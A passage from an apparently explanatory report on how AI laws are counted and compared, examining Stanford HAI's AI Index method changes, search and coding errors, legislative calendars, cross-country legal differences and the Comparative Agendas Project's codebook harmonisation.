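A researcher could also deliberately choose a model and prompt that give the desired result. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. The figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. An advocacy group could try ten prompts for coding AI laws as "burdensome" and publish the results from the one that makes state laws look stricter every year.

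These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Errors were also most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion. But many comparisons of AI laws are just as close. Only two laws separate Texas from New York in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, so a few coding errors could determine which state appears to have more laws with penalties.

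Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about statistical corrections than Egami and colleagues. Using 100 human-coded texts alone kept false findings to about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. Corrections also reduced false findings, but they led researchers to miss many more real differences. With 1,000 human-coded texts, using those texts alone gave the best results on average.

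In the penalty example, by contrast, the model's labels made the estimate more precise. This is probably because the invented model is over 90% accurate, while the real models did much worse on many of the 37 tasks. Egami and colleagues note that more accurate labels make the correction more efficient. A team can check whether a model's labels improve its estimate by calculating the margin of error with and without them.

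Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose their models and prompts before seeing the results, and to report every combination they tried. A tracker could apply this by publishing a range. If three reasonable prompts produce counts of 150, 156 and 190 laws with penalties, it should publish all three.

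## How methods create or hide trends

A count of AI laws can rise because legislatures pass more, or because researchers search more places, use better tools or accept more laws as relevant. Both have affected the AI Index. Stanford HAI has changed the set of countries in every edition since 2022, and in 2026 it replaced its method.

### The AI Index from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index covered 25 countries, according to HAI's *AI Policy and Governance*. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* covered 127, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* covered 128. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* covered 114 because some countries' legal databases had become hard to access. These three reports counted a national law if it contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language.

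For 2026, Stanford HAI covered only the G20 and switched to data from Digital Policy Alert, which combines automated search, AI analysis and manual checks. According to Stanford HAI, the search now covers other terms, such as "algorithm", and Google's Gemini model discards texts below a relevance threshold. A law can therefore be counted without containing the exact phrase, but a passing mention is no longer enough.

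The editions do not print a number for every year, so the table has gaps.

| Year | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2024 edition without passing mentions | 2025 edition | 2026 edition (G20 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | | 3 | 3 | | |
| 2018 | | 13 | 7 | | |
| 2019 | | 12 | 9 | | |
| 2020 | | 26 | 18 | | |
| 2021 | | 30 | 20 | | |
| 2022 | 37 | 39 | 21 | Over 40 | |
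| 2023 | – | 28 | 20 | 30 | |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 40 | |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | 11 |
| Total | 123 | 152 (148 in the text) | 99 | 204 | 96 |

Joining the last two columns into one series would show an apparent fall of almost three-quarters in AI lawmaking in 2025, mostly or entirely because the method changed and the data covered about 100 fewer countries.

The two series still differ when the smaller countries are left out. The nine G20 countries with published totals in both editions had 101 laws combined by the end of 2024 under the old method, but 88 by the end of 2025 under the new one. Russia dropped from 20 to 5 and the United States from 27 to 25, while Japan rose from 4 to 10. A running total of enacted laws should not fall unless laws are repealed, and repeals might explain a drop of only one or two. Many of the Russian laws in the old count probably mentioned AI only in passing.

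### Which claims about growth survive

Every edition supports the claim that national AI laws were very rare in 2016 and became much more common afterwards. The growth factor is much less reliable. The 2025 edition's rise from 1 law to 40 is a fortyfold increase, but if the search had missed one law from 2016, the true increase would be twentyfold. The G20 series starts at zero, so it has no growth factor.

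Steady growth is also doubtful. The 2024 edition sorts laws by how much they concern AI. Laws that mention AI only in passing account for eight of the nine laws by which the yearly count rose from 2021 to 2022, and ten of the eleven by which it fell in 2023. Without them, the count stayed between 18 and 21 from 2020 to 2023. One of these laws was a US spending act that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in AI and other fields.

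In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that legislative activity in the G20 "has been on the rise" since 2016. The country totals add up to 96 laws, with none from 2016 and 11 from 2025. That leaves an average of 10.6 laws a year for 2017 to 2024, so the 2025 count was close to average, and at least one earlier year must have matched or exceeded it.

Charts of running totals hide this sort of plateau. The one Our World in Data publishes would keep climbing even if the G20 countries passed exactly 11 laws every year.

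### Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings

Until 2025, the AI Index also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in the records of parliamentary debates. This measures how widely legislators talk about AI. Speeches for and against regulation count equally, and neither kind changes the law. Stanford HAI found that countries with more mentions generally had more AI laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions.

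In the 2024 edition, mentions rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The 2025 edition lowered the 2023 figure to 1,557 and gave 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21%. Comparing the figures first published for each year would instead show a fall of 13% between 2023 and 2024.

The number of places had fallen from 80 to 75, and several mentions in one session now counted as one. Stanford HAI described the differences from earlier totals as "minor", but they were large for some countries. The United Kingdom's total since 2016 fell from 1,490 to 710, even though the later figure covers an extra year. Spain's rose from 886 to 1,200, an increase equal to the 314 mentions it added in 2024. Spain overtook the United Kingdom because of the new counting rule.

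Counting by session prevents one long debate from dominating the total, but it also caps the count at the number of sessions. If a parliament meets 100 times a year and somebody mentions AI every time, its count stays at 100 however much more time it spends on the subject. China can add at most one mention a year because the team could search only one annual document, the premier's report on the government's work.

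The policy chapter of the 2026 edition drops this series and counts witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI highlights that their number grew about twentyfold, from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. There were 131 in 2023, so the same data also show a 22% fall from 2023 to 2025.

### How search errors distort growth

The effect of search errors on a trend follows from a simple formula:

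observed count = recall × true AI bills + false-positive rate × other bills

In an invented example, a legislature considers 10,000 bills every year. A search finds 80% of the AI bills and wrongly selects 0.5% of the others. In the first two rows of the table, the true number of AI bills triples. In the last two rows, the true number stays the same but the search improves.

| Invented example | True AI bills | Recall | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | Observed count |
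|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth, early year | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 49.5 | 129.5 |
| Real growth, late year | 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 48.5 | 288.5 |
| Better search, early year | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 49.5 | 109.5 |
| Better search, late year | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 49.5 | 139.5 |

Adding roughly the same number of irrelevant bills to both years makes threefold growth look like 2.2-fold growth. Improving the search raises the count by 27%, even though nothing has changed in the legislature.

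A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true number:

true AI bills = (observed count − false-positive rate × all bills) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the early year of real growth, this gives (129.5 − 50) / 0.795, or 100. For the late year it gives 300.

Using precision to correct a count is riskier in comparisons over time, because precision changes as AI bills become more common, even if the search stays the same. In this example, precision rises from 62% to 83%. A team that measured precision only in the late year and applied it to both years would estimate 135 AI bills in the early year instead of 100, and would still find only 2.2-fold growth.

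To use the formula, the team also needs to know the error rates for each year. A test on recent bills is weak evidence of how well the search works on bills from 2016.

### Changing vocabulary

Recall can change even when the search terms stay the same, because legislators change their language. Alabama passed a law in 2022 that stops police from using a facial recognition match as the only basis for an arrest. Its title, as Stanford HAI lists it, begins with "Artificial Intelligence". A search for that phrase would have missed a law with the same provisions that mentioned only "facial recognition".

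A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" can show growth in AI laws when only the wording of the laws has changed. For example, a legislature might pass ten laws a year on software that scores job applicants or benefit claims. If two of those laws used the phrase in 2016 and eight did in 2025, the search would show fourfold growth.

As a phrase becomes popular, it also appears in more laws on other subjects. California's 2022 budget gave $1.3 million to a state university to improve its campus childcare centre, including an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom". A Kyrgyz law of the same year set up a park for creative industries and included AI among them. If such mentions raised the false-positive rate in the invented example from 0.5% to 1%, the count for a year with 100 true AI bills would rise by 38%, from 129.5 to 179.

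The two effects can occur together, and both raise the count. Changes in vocabulary can also lower it if legislators switch from "artificial intelligence" to narrower terms such as "chatbot" or "frontier model". A team can check for this by reading a sample of laws on one activity, such as hiring, from each period and recording which terms they use.

### Harder searching and late additions

Growing interest in AI gives trackers more staff, more users who report missing bills and more reason to search obscure sources. A tracker founded in 2023 may follow new bills daily but reconstruct earlier years from whatever sources are easy to find. Its data will then show less activity in those earlier years than there was.

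A related problem is that counts for the most recent year tend to be incomplete, because some laws reach official databases late and researchers find others only after publication. The AI Index's count for 2022 rose from 37 to 39 and then to more than 40 in successive editions, and its count for 2023 rose from 28 to 30. The 2025 edition has ten more laws for the years up to 2022 than the chart in the 2024 edition, although it covers fewer countries. The US state count for 2023 rose from 38 to 49, probably in part because the team added laws from MultiState's tracker.

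If the figures for older years are nearly complete and the newest one isn't, growth will look too slow. One solution is to compare the first figure published for each year, since these have all had about the same time to be completed. The first figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were 37, 28 and 40, although the changes in coverage still affect them.

When Stanford HAI revised its data for the 2025 edition, it also left out laws that had since been repealed. Legislatures have had more time to repeal a law from 2017 than one from 2024, so this rule makes the early counts look lower and growth look faster. The same edition dated some amended laws by the year AI was added. A French law of 2021 on access to cultural works appears among the laws of 2024 because an amendment that year let a regulator use AI to monitor online platforms. This dating is sensible, but it shifts laws to later years.

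### Coding drift

Coding drift is gradual change in how people apply a code, over time or between teams. Coders may become stricter as they see more cases, or new coders may learn from examples instead of the written definition. Language models can cause the same problem when their provider updates them.

Drift matters most when a trend rests on a few items. In its 2024 report, Stanford HAI classified laws as "expansive" if they increased a country's AI capabilities and "restrictive" if they limited the use of AI, and a law could be both. The report describes a growing shift towards restriction. Restrictive laws rose by one a year, from 5 in 2020 to 8 in 2023, while expansive laws numbered 16, 12, 17 and 13 over the same years.

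The shift may be real, but it depends on three extra laws among 128 countries. A coder who became slightly more willing to call a disclosure duty "restrictive" could produce the same pattern. To test for this, coders could reclassify a random mix of old and new laws with the dates hidden. If today's coders also found 5 restrictive laws for 2020, a change in coding standards would be an unlikely explanation.

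### Legislative calendars

The odd-year sessions of some US states can create false trends. The two-year cycle of Congress can too, because sponsors reintroduce many lapsed bills in the first year of the next Congress.

The AI Index counted 134 federal AI bills in 2021, 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Stanford HAI reported that the number had "more than doubled" in 2023, and linked the rise to public awareness of systems such as ChatGPT. But this compares the second year of one Congress with the first year of the next. The count rose 35% between the first years of the two Congresses, 2021 and 2023. The total for a whole Congress rose about 77%, from 222 bills to 392, using the later edition's figures for 2023 and 2024. Growth was substantial by any of these measures, but the one-year doubling overstates it.

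Success rates have the same weakness. The 2023 edition highlighted a jump in the share of federal AI bills that became law, from 2% in 2021 to 10% in 2022. Some bills that pass in a Congress's second year, such as the AI Training Act, were introduced in its first, so dividing a year's laws by that year's new bills compares different sets of bills. Over the whole Congress, 12 of 222 bills became law, or about 5%.

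Including an unfinished period can make a rising count appear to fall. Halfway through the 2023–24 Congress, committee reports had mentioned AI 48 times, fewer than in the whole previous Congress. Stanford HAI warned readers that the period was incomplete. By the end, the count had reached 136, which was 84% higher than in the previous Congress.

### Raw counts and shares of all legislation

Legislatures also vary in how much they do overall. If a parliament passes twice as many laws on every subject, its AI laws will double without any special interest in AI. Dividing by all legislation corrects for this:

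measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a legislature considers 10,000 bills in one year and 15,000 in the next, with 100 true AI bills in each. If the search still finds 80% of AI bills and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the observed count rises from 129.5 to 154.5 because the search picks up more irrelevant bills. The measured share of AI bills falls from 1.3% to 1.0%, while the true share falls from 1% to 0.67%. The measured share therefore moves in the right direction, but it is too high in both years and falls too little. Dividing by all bills adjusts the trend for the number of bills but does not correct the search errors.

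Whether to use the raw number of AI laws or their share of all laws passed depends on the question. Shares suit research on attention, such as the Comparative Agendas Project's. Raw numbers are closer to what matters for compliance, because a company has to obey five new AI laws whether the legislature passed 100 other laws that year or 1,000.

The numerator and denominator also need to use the same unit and the same legislative stage. Dividing AI provisions by whole acts would inflate the AI share for countries that combine many subjects in one law. Dividing AI bills by enacted laws would make the share rise whenever a legislature became deadlocked.

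### Keeping a series comparable

The easiest protection is to keep frozen versions of the data. An article that cites a live page may soon cite numbers that no longer appear there. The June 2025 archived copy of Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) shows the old phrase count for 116 places, while the April 2026 copy shows the new G20 data. Because the site keeps dated copies, a reader can still find out which series an author used. The Emerging Technology Observatory also provides a checksum with each numbered release of AGORA. This short code, calculated from the file, lets users confirm that they have an identical copy.

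To make an old count comparable with a new one, the team has to apply the new rules to the old years, because a frozen version only preserves the old count. Stanford HAI did this in 2026 by recounting the G20 back to 2016, so its new series is more internally consistent than one that joined old counts to new ones.

Recoding has limits, however. Search terms chosen in 2026 may fit recent laws better than laws from 2016, and the recount would then show growth that came from the choice of terms. The list should therefore include older terms, such as "expert system" and "automated processing". Recoding also requires the original texts. Digital Policy Alert's system stores the full text of documents that pass its first screening, but only the address and the decision for those it rejects. Applying a broader rule would mean downloading the rejected documents again, and some may have disappeared.

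If recoding every year would take too much work, a team can count the laws from a few years with both methods. If the old method finds 40 laws in a year and the new one finds 30, the team can multiply earlier totals by 0.75 to get a rough joined series. This works only if the ratio is stable. For the nine G20 countries together, the ratio of the new total to the old one is 0.87, even though the new total includes an extra year. Multiplying Russia's old total by that ratio gives 17 laws, but the new method finds 5. For Japan, the same calculation gives 3 or 4, but the new method finds 10. The overlap should therefore cover several years and give results for each country.

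A revision log lets users see why past figures changed. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition mentions the change of method but does not show how much each part of that change affected the figures. A revision log could show this in a few columns.

| Invented log | First published | Found late | Added by new rule | Removed as errors | Revised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | +6 | +12 | −3 | 115 |
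| 2025 | 150 | +10 | +8 | −4 | 164 |

Growth falls from 50% to 43% after the revision. The laws found late would alone have raised it to 51%, so users can see that the new rule caused most of the change, by adding more laws to 2024 than to 2025. They can undo the rule and recover the old series if it suits their question better.

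## Comparing jurisdictions with different legal systems

Stanford HAI's AI Index ranks G20 countries by the number of AI-related laws they enacted from 2016 to 2025. The United States comes first with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. France and Japan have 10 each, Italy 9, the United Kingdom 6, Germany and Russia 5 each, Brazil 3 and Australia 2. Argentina, Canada, China and India have one each.

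China ranks low even though *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes it as the first country with binding rules on generative AI. The ranking covers only laws that legislatures passed, and those rules came from government agencies.

The ranking also leaves out some G20 members. Our World in Data lists 18 countries in the dataset: the 14 above plus Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. These four presumably have no AI laws. Indonesia, the European Union and the African Union belong to the G20 but are not in the data.

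### Law made outside national parliaments

China regulates AI mainly through agency rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, and notes that a general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been enacted.

| Chinese instrument | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Providers register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
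| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Labels on synthetic media, and consent from the people it imitates |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Lawful training data, security assessments and content consistent with "core socialist values" |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

China's one law in the ranking may be its amended Cybersecurity Law, which added AI provisions that took effect in January 2026.

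Even a coder who wanted to include agency rules might misclassify the generative AI measures as voluntary guidance by relying on the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). This survey of what parliaments do about AI calls the measures an "administrative guideline" and not a formal legislative act. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) calls them a binding administrative measure. That description is more useful here because providers have to comply.

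In Europe, much of the law is made above the national level. The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, but the EU has no row in the G20 data. Stanford HAI does not mention adding EU laws to the totals for France, Germany and Italy in its description of the method, so the data probably do not include the act.

The EU AI Act may lower the totals of member states. The Inter-Parliamentary Union observes that the act reduces the need for national AI laws, although some parliaments have legislated on specific issues such as deepfakes. National laws that help implement the act can still count. In 2024, for example, Austria passed a law to set up an AI service centre that was expected to help prepare for the act. If Austria were in the G20, a tally like this one could include the service centre law but leave out the act itself.

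Stanford HAI's timeline and ranking use "AI law" in different senses. The timeline describes Italy as the first EU member state to pass an AI law, in September 2025, yet the ranking lists 10 for France and 5 for Germany. In the timeline, the phrase evidently refers to a broad law on AI as a whole, while the ranking includes any law sufficiently relevant to AI.

Federal countries also make law below the national level. The ranking leaves out US state laws, which the AI Index counts separately. That count is 416 from 2016 to 2025, more than 16 times the federal total, and includes 62 from California. The ranking also leaves out the laws of German, Australian and Indian states and Canadian provinces, for which the AI Index has no separate count. France and Japan are unitary states, so one national law there may cover what would take 50 separate state laws in the United States.

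### Testing the ranking with omitted instruments

One way to test a ranking is to add a class of instrument it omits and see which positions change. The table shows two separate tests, one adding the EU AI Act to each member state's total and the other adding agency rules and executive orders to the national laws.

| Country | National laws | With the EU AI Act | With agency rules and executive orders |
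|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 25 | At least 83 |
| South Korea | 17 | 17 | Unknown |
| France | 10 | 11 | Unknown |
| Japan | 10 | 10 | Unknown |
| Italy | 9 | 10 | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 | Unknown |
| Germany | 5 | 6 | Unknown |
| Russia | 5 | 5 | Unknown |
| China | 1 | 1 | At least 5 |

Adding one EU law moves France ahead of Japan, brings Italy level with Japan and brings Germany level with the United Kingdom. The top two places do not change, but the order in the middle of the ranking depends on differences of one or two laws.

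The last column is harder to interpret because it counts American and Chinese rules differently. The American figure adds the 58 federal regulations that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 alone by searching the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence". The Chinese figure adds the four agency rules, which are a short list of the most important ones. The gap between the two countries grows from 24 to 78, but a similar search of Chinese agency documents would probably find many more rules.

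Among the regulations that Stanford HAI describes, the order reverses if we count only those that set general duties for companies offering AI services to the public. All four Chinese rules set such duties. Stanford HAI describes seven of the 58 American regulations in detail, and none of the seven sets them. Five are executive orders that mainly direct government agencies, for example to promote AI exports or AI education. The other two restrict exports of chips and AI models and transfers of sensitive data to certain countries.

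Adding all 416 state laws to the federal total would give the United States 441 laws, but they don't all apply in any one place. A business that operates only in California is subject to the 25 federal laws and California's 62, or 87 in total, while one that operates only in Missouri, which has passed none, is subject to just the 25 federal laws. By the same method, a business in France is subject to the 10 French laws and the EU AI Act, or 11 in total. These totals are rough, because the state count uses a different search rule and many of the laws put no duties on businesses. But they are closer to what a business needs to know than a national ranking is.

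A study of which lawmakers are active should give the EU and each member state separate rows, because adding the AI Act to every member state's total would count one EU law 27 times. But if the study is about the rules that apply in a place, the act belongs in every member state's total.

### Functional equivalents

Comparative lawyers often deal with differences in legal form by looking for functional equivalents, which are instruments that do the same job in different legal systems. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) takes this approach to compare the EU's AI Act, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, China's interim measures on generative AI, and bills from Canada and Brazil.

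All five were central to their jurisdictions' plans for AI, but none would count toward the G20 ranking. The executive order and the Chinese measures are not acts of a legislature, the two bills have not become law, and the ranking has no row for the EU.

A tally of national statutes gives China, the EU and California a zero for labelling AI-generated content, even though each has binding rules on it. China's rules are in a separate agency measure, and the EU's are part of the AI Act. California's are in a state law, the AI Transparency Act, which requires providers of large generative AI tools to offer watermarking and free detection tools.

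The ranking can also err in the opposite direction. It counts Japan's 2025 law on AI research and development, although the law's main purpose, as Stanford HAI describes it, is to promote AI. The law defines the responsibilities of public bodies, research institutions and businesses, requires a national AI plan and sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. A functional comparison would put it beside other countries' national strategies as well as their laws.

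Legal form still matters, because some instruments are easier to undo than others. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, whereas only Congress could have repealed a statute. Instruments that impose similar duties can also have different purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Chinese duties serve state control of content and give individuals little means of redress. A labelling rule in China and one in California may be equivalent for a study of what companies must do, but not for a study of civil liberties.

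Functional equivalents are also difficult to count. A researcher comparing one major instrument from each of five jurisdictions can choose them by hand, but a team counting every equivalent would need a rule for deciding which of the thousands of agency documents in each country serve the same function as a statute. The simplest solution is to record form and function in separate fields and let users choose which to count.

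### How national codebooks drifted apart

The Comparative Agendas Project (CAP) faced a similar problem with policy topics. In *Gone Fishing*, Bevan calls the name a misnomer because CAP is a network of many projects with different funders and goals. Each national team started from the American codebook and adapted it to its own country.

The original list had 225 subtopics. By July 2014, fifteen national projects had more than 450 between them, according to Bevan's chapter in the book by Baumgartner and colleagues. Most changes were small. Some teams added codes for religions important in their country's politics, and others split the code for freedom of speech and religion in two.

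A few changes affected whole policy areas. Besides detailed immigration codes, several teams added codes for cultural policy, such as protecting the national language or film industry, which had no real equivalent in the American list. Fishing was also a problem because the American codes covered it only loosely under agriculture.

Each team checked its coding carefully, but separately from the other teams. High agreement between two Danish coders showed that they understood the Danish codebook in the same way, but it did not show that a Danish coder and a French coder would agree about the same law.

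Researchers who compared countries in those years checked whether the differences affected their results. One method was to repeat the analysis, leaving out a different topic each time. If the result changed greatly without immigration, for example, the codebooks' different treatment of immigration might explain it. The early findings passed this test, but Bevan warns that later ones might not have. A team ranking AI laws could run the same check by recalculating the ranking without defence laws, then without deepfake laws, and so on.

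### The master codebook

In 2012, the leaders of several national projects asked Bevan to finish a common codebook. He wanted to allow accurate comparisons across every dataset, find a middle ground instead of making everyone adopt one country's codebook, and avoid recoding wherever possible. He knew the American and British codebooks best but used neither as the standard, because few countries have a secondary mortgage market like the American one or a monarchy like the British one.

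Bevan asked each team to translate its codebook into English and to code the same selection of UK Acts of Parliament. He read the codebooks, graded the exercises and spent two days with each team, discussing the cases on which its coding differed. Sometimes the team agreed to recode its data. Otherwise Bevan recorded the difference in a crosswalk, a table that converts each national code into a code in the master codebook.

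Everyone in the exercise coded the same British laws, so differences in the results could be attributed to the coders. If two teams had coded only their own countries' laws, the differences could also have come from the laws. But a test on British laws can't show whether a team codes its own country's laws correctly. Bevan also gives no figure for agreement between the teams, so readers can't judge how much the process improved it.

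Bevan's first draft had 21 major topics and about 230 subtopics. After the visits he reduced the subtopics to 213, and the teams debated the result at a 2013 conference in Antwerp. The final version kept those numbers but changed many of the names to make sense in more countries. Immigration and culture became major topics, and fishing got its own subtopic under agriculture.

### What merging lost

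A crosswalk can automatically merge one team's detailed codes into broader ones, but splitting another team's broad codes would require rereading the documents. Most teams had little money left, so the master codebook often kept only the distinctions that every team could already make.

The teams had drawn the boundaries between their policing codes in different places, because some countries have a national police force, others have local forces and many have both. Bevan merged codes that he could not define consistently. Researchers can still compare total attention to policing, but they can't use the master codes to tell whether a parliament was concerned with national or local forces.

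Merging the codes for foreign countries also removed detail. The one exception was a combined code for the European Union and Western Europe, which remained because many teams could not separate the two.

The loss is limited because teams add the master codes to their datasets while keeping the national codes, and users can still search the original text. Someone who studies only French policing can use the French codes. The loss affects comparisons between countries, which the master codebook was meant to make possible.

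### Real differences between countries

While working on the codebook, Bevan often heard that some topic "is not a policy here". He took these complaints as evidence that the categories were valid. Switzerland has no coast, so a codebook that showed as much attention to fishing there as in Denmark would be wrong. The definition of fishing policy has to be the same in both countries, even if they have different numbers of fishing laws.

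From 1978 to 2008, the US Congress dealt with far more defence bills and laws than the Swiss parliament did. Switzerland is neutral, has not taken major military action since 1815 and, as a share of its economy, generally spends less than a third as much on defence as the United States. A team that broadened the Swiss definition of defence until the totals looked similar would have removed a real difference.

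Swiss legislators passed few laws on defence, but from 1995 to 2003 the subject appeared more often on the front page of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* than in the data from the *New York Times* index. Bevan attributes this to the Swiss press's interest in events abroad. The comparison is rough, since one source is a front page and the other is an index of a whole newspaper. Still, it is a reason not to rely on one kind of document to measure a country's interest in a subject.

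Differences can also change over time. In some years, cultural policy accounted for up to 7.4% of new French laws. The British parliament used to pass cultural laws fairly regularly, but almost stopped after Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in 1979. A codebook without a topic for culture would have hidden both the French laws and the British decline.

Some differences in AI law reflect real differences between countries. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips because it is strong in the chip industry, and most countries have no reason to do so. American defence acts contain many AI sections because Congress passes a defence act every year. Removing export controls and defence from the American total would make it look more like Japan's, but would also hide much of what is distinctive about American AI policy.

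### A crosswalk for AI instruments

CAP avoids one of the problems with the G20 ranking by keeping different levels of government and different instruments apart. It has separate datasets for the European Union, each country, Florida and Pennsylvania. Within countries, American executive orders, British statutory instruments (rules ministers make under powers from parliament), French decrees and Israeli regulations each have their own series. Users can add these series together, but CAP does not publish the sum as a country's total.

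A tracker of AI law could do the same with a short crosswalk.

| Local form | Who issues it | Level | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Legislature | Supranational | Companies and governments |
| Act of the US Congress | Legislature | National | Companies and governments |
| Act of a US state | Legislature | Subnational | Companies and governments in that state |
| Chinese provisions or interim measures | Agencies | National | Companies |
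| US executive order | President | National | Mainly federal agencies |
| Japanese AI guidelines | Government | National | Nobody |

The columns show the usual position for each form, but coders would still need to check individual documents. The tracker should also keep the local name of each instrument, so that a later team that disagrees with the conversion can change one row of the table instead of rereading every document.

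Some of the data for a broader ranking may already exist. According to Stanford HAI, the software behind the G20 count labels each document as primary legislation, secondary regulation, an executive order or a strategy. Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* covers legislatures, executive branches and courts in the G20, all EU member states and Switzerland. The AI Index could publish a column for each type of instrument if the software searches agencies' websites as thoroughly as parliaments'.

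When several authorities issue a rule together, coders may count it more than once. Seven Chinese authorities jointly issued the generative AI measures, so a search of all their websites could find the same document seven times.

### Searching and coding in the original language

A search for AI law also has to use each country's own legal terms. A translation of "artificial intelligence", which earlier editions of the AI Index relied on, can miss rules that use a different concept. Two of the four Chinese instruments have titles about "algorithmic recommendation" and "deep synthesis", and translating "deepfake" from English might not produce the second term. Digital Policy Alert's software now searches for several terms in each source's language. Someone who knows the local law should help choose these terms, because a dictionary translation may not be the term a ministry prefers.

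English accounts of foreign law are also inconsistent. *Who Governs the Machine?* refers to China's deep synthesis "measures", while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) call them "provisions". The last paper classifies the provisions as formal departmental regulation and the generative AI measures as transitional. A coder working from English summaries could therefore record one instrument twice or put it in the wrong category. Recording the title in the original language would prevent this.

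The documents can be hard to find. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of public documents, collected Chinese agency documents from several official websites. The science ministry's site keeps only material from late 2023 onwards, so the researchers took all of the ministry's documents from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. A team that used only the live site would have concluded that the ministry had published nothing before then.

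The same study shows how applying the same procedure to every document can affect countries differently. The researchers limited every document to 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 documents from the American Federal Register and none of the others. If penalties tend to come near the end of a document, a coder would miss more of them in the American documents.

To find out how much language affects coding, a team could adapt Bevan's exercise. It could choose about 20 instruments from different legal systems, including a Chinese agency measure, an EU regulation and a US state act. Some coders would work from the originals and others from translations. If coders disagreed more between the two groups than within them, translation would be a likely cause. Lawyers from each country could then decide which answers were right.

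Few teams can read every language they need. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that its team's language coverage varied and that two people had to check any low-confidence record.

### Countries with little coverage

Even perfect coding can't correct for documents that nobody collected. AGORA is the clearest example, because most of its documents are American. Many are also only proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Suppose 20% of AGORA's American documents and 40% of its Brazilian ones mention penalties. The difference could reflect the two countries' laws, or it could arise because the team collected hundreds of minor American bills but only a few Brazilian ones, including the best-known.

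A collection of documents can cover many countries but represent them unevenly. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about AI rules using 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. Of these jurisdictions, 45 have only one document each, and the other 23 account for the remaining 197.

| Region | Jurisdictions | Documents | Documents per jurisdiction |
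|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 95 | 23.8 |
| Asia | 17 | 67 | 3.9 |
| Europe | 23 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Africa | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| International | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| South America | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Oceania | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Ford and colleagues say that most countries need only one or two main documents, and that the distribution of documents across countries reflects regulatory approaches and the availability of documents, not how active regulators are. Relying on so few documents is reasonable for a system that answers questions. But ten countries in the G20 ranking have at least two AI laws, before counting agency rules or strategies, so one document often gives an incomplete picture.

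When a country has only one document in the collection, percentages also become meaningless, because the share of its documents that contain penalties, for example, can only be 0% or 100%. Ford and colleagues treated about two-thirds of the collection as unstructured policy documents, such as strategies and white papers, so one country's only document may be a strategy and another's a law. Differences between the two would reflect which documents were collected more than how the countries regulate AI.

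Ford and colleagues tested the system with 50 questions and used a language model to score how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 1. Questions about one jurisdiction scored 0.92 on average, while comparisons scored 0.75. For a question comparing the national AI strategies of Egypt and India, the system found details only for Egypt. Its answer included a note that the sources lacked specific information about India and that it could not fully make the comparison. The answer scored zero for relevance, but it was better than an invented comparison.

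If the system finds no documents for an EU member state, it uses EU rules instead. This is sensible for a question about the law that applies in a country such as Portugal, but it would be misleading in a count of national laws, because a country whose laws nobody had collected would appear to have the same rules as the rest of the EU.

Rankings should likewise show where information is missing. A zero can mean that a team searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that it never searched. In this invented example, the last column distinguishes these cases.

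| Invented example | National laws | Agency rules | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 12 | 30 | Complete, in the original language |
| Country B | 0 | 4 | Complete, in the original language |
| Country C | 0 | Not searched | Legislature only, in the original language |
| Country D | 1 | 1 | English sources only |

A team could rank countries A, B and C by national laws, but only A and B by laws and agency rules together. Country D's two documents may be all of its AI law or only the translated part, so it belongs in a separate list until someone who reads its language has searched its official sources.

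## Testing whether governance is keeping pace with AI

Most published claims about whether governance is keeping pace with AI are based only on government activity, usually a count of laws or strategies. They rarely include a measure of what governance should be keeping pace with, such as AI capabilities or the harm AI systems cause.

### The evidence behind published claims

The policy chapter of the 2026 AI Index opens with the claim that "legislative activity continued to grow at every level". Stanford HAI's figures for US states support this, but its G20 count for 2025 was close to the average of earlier years.

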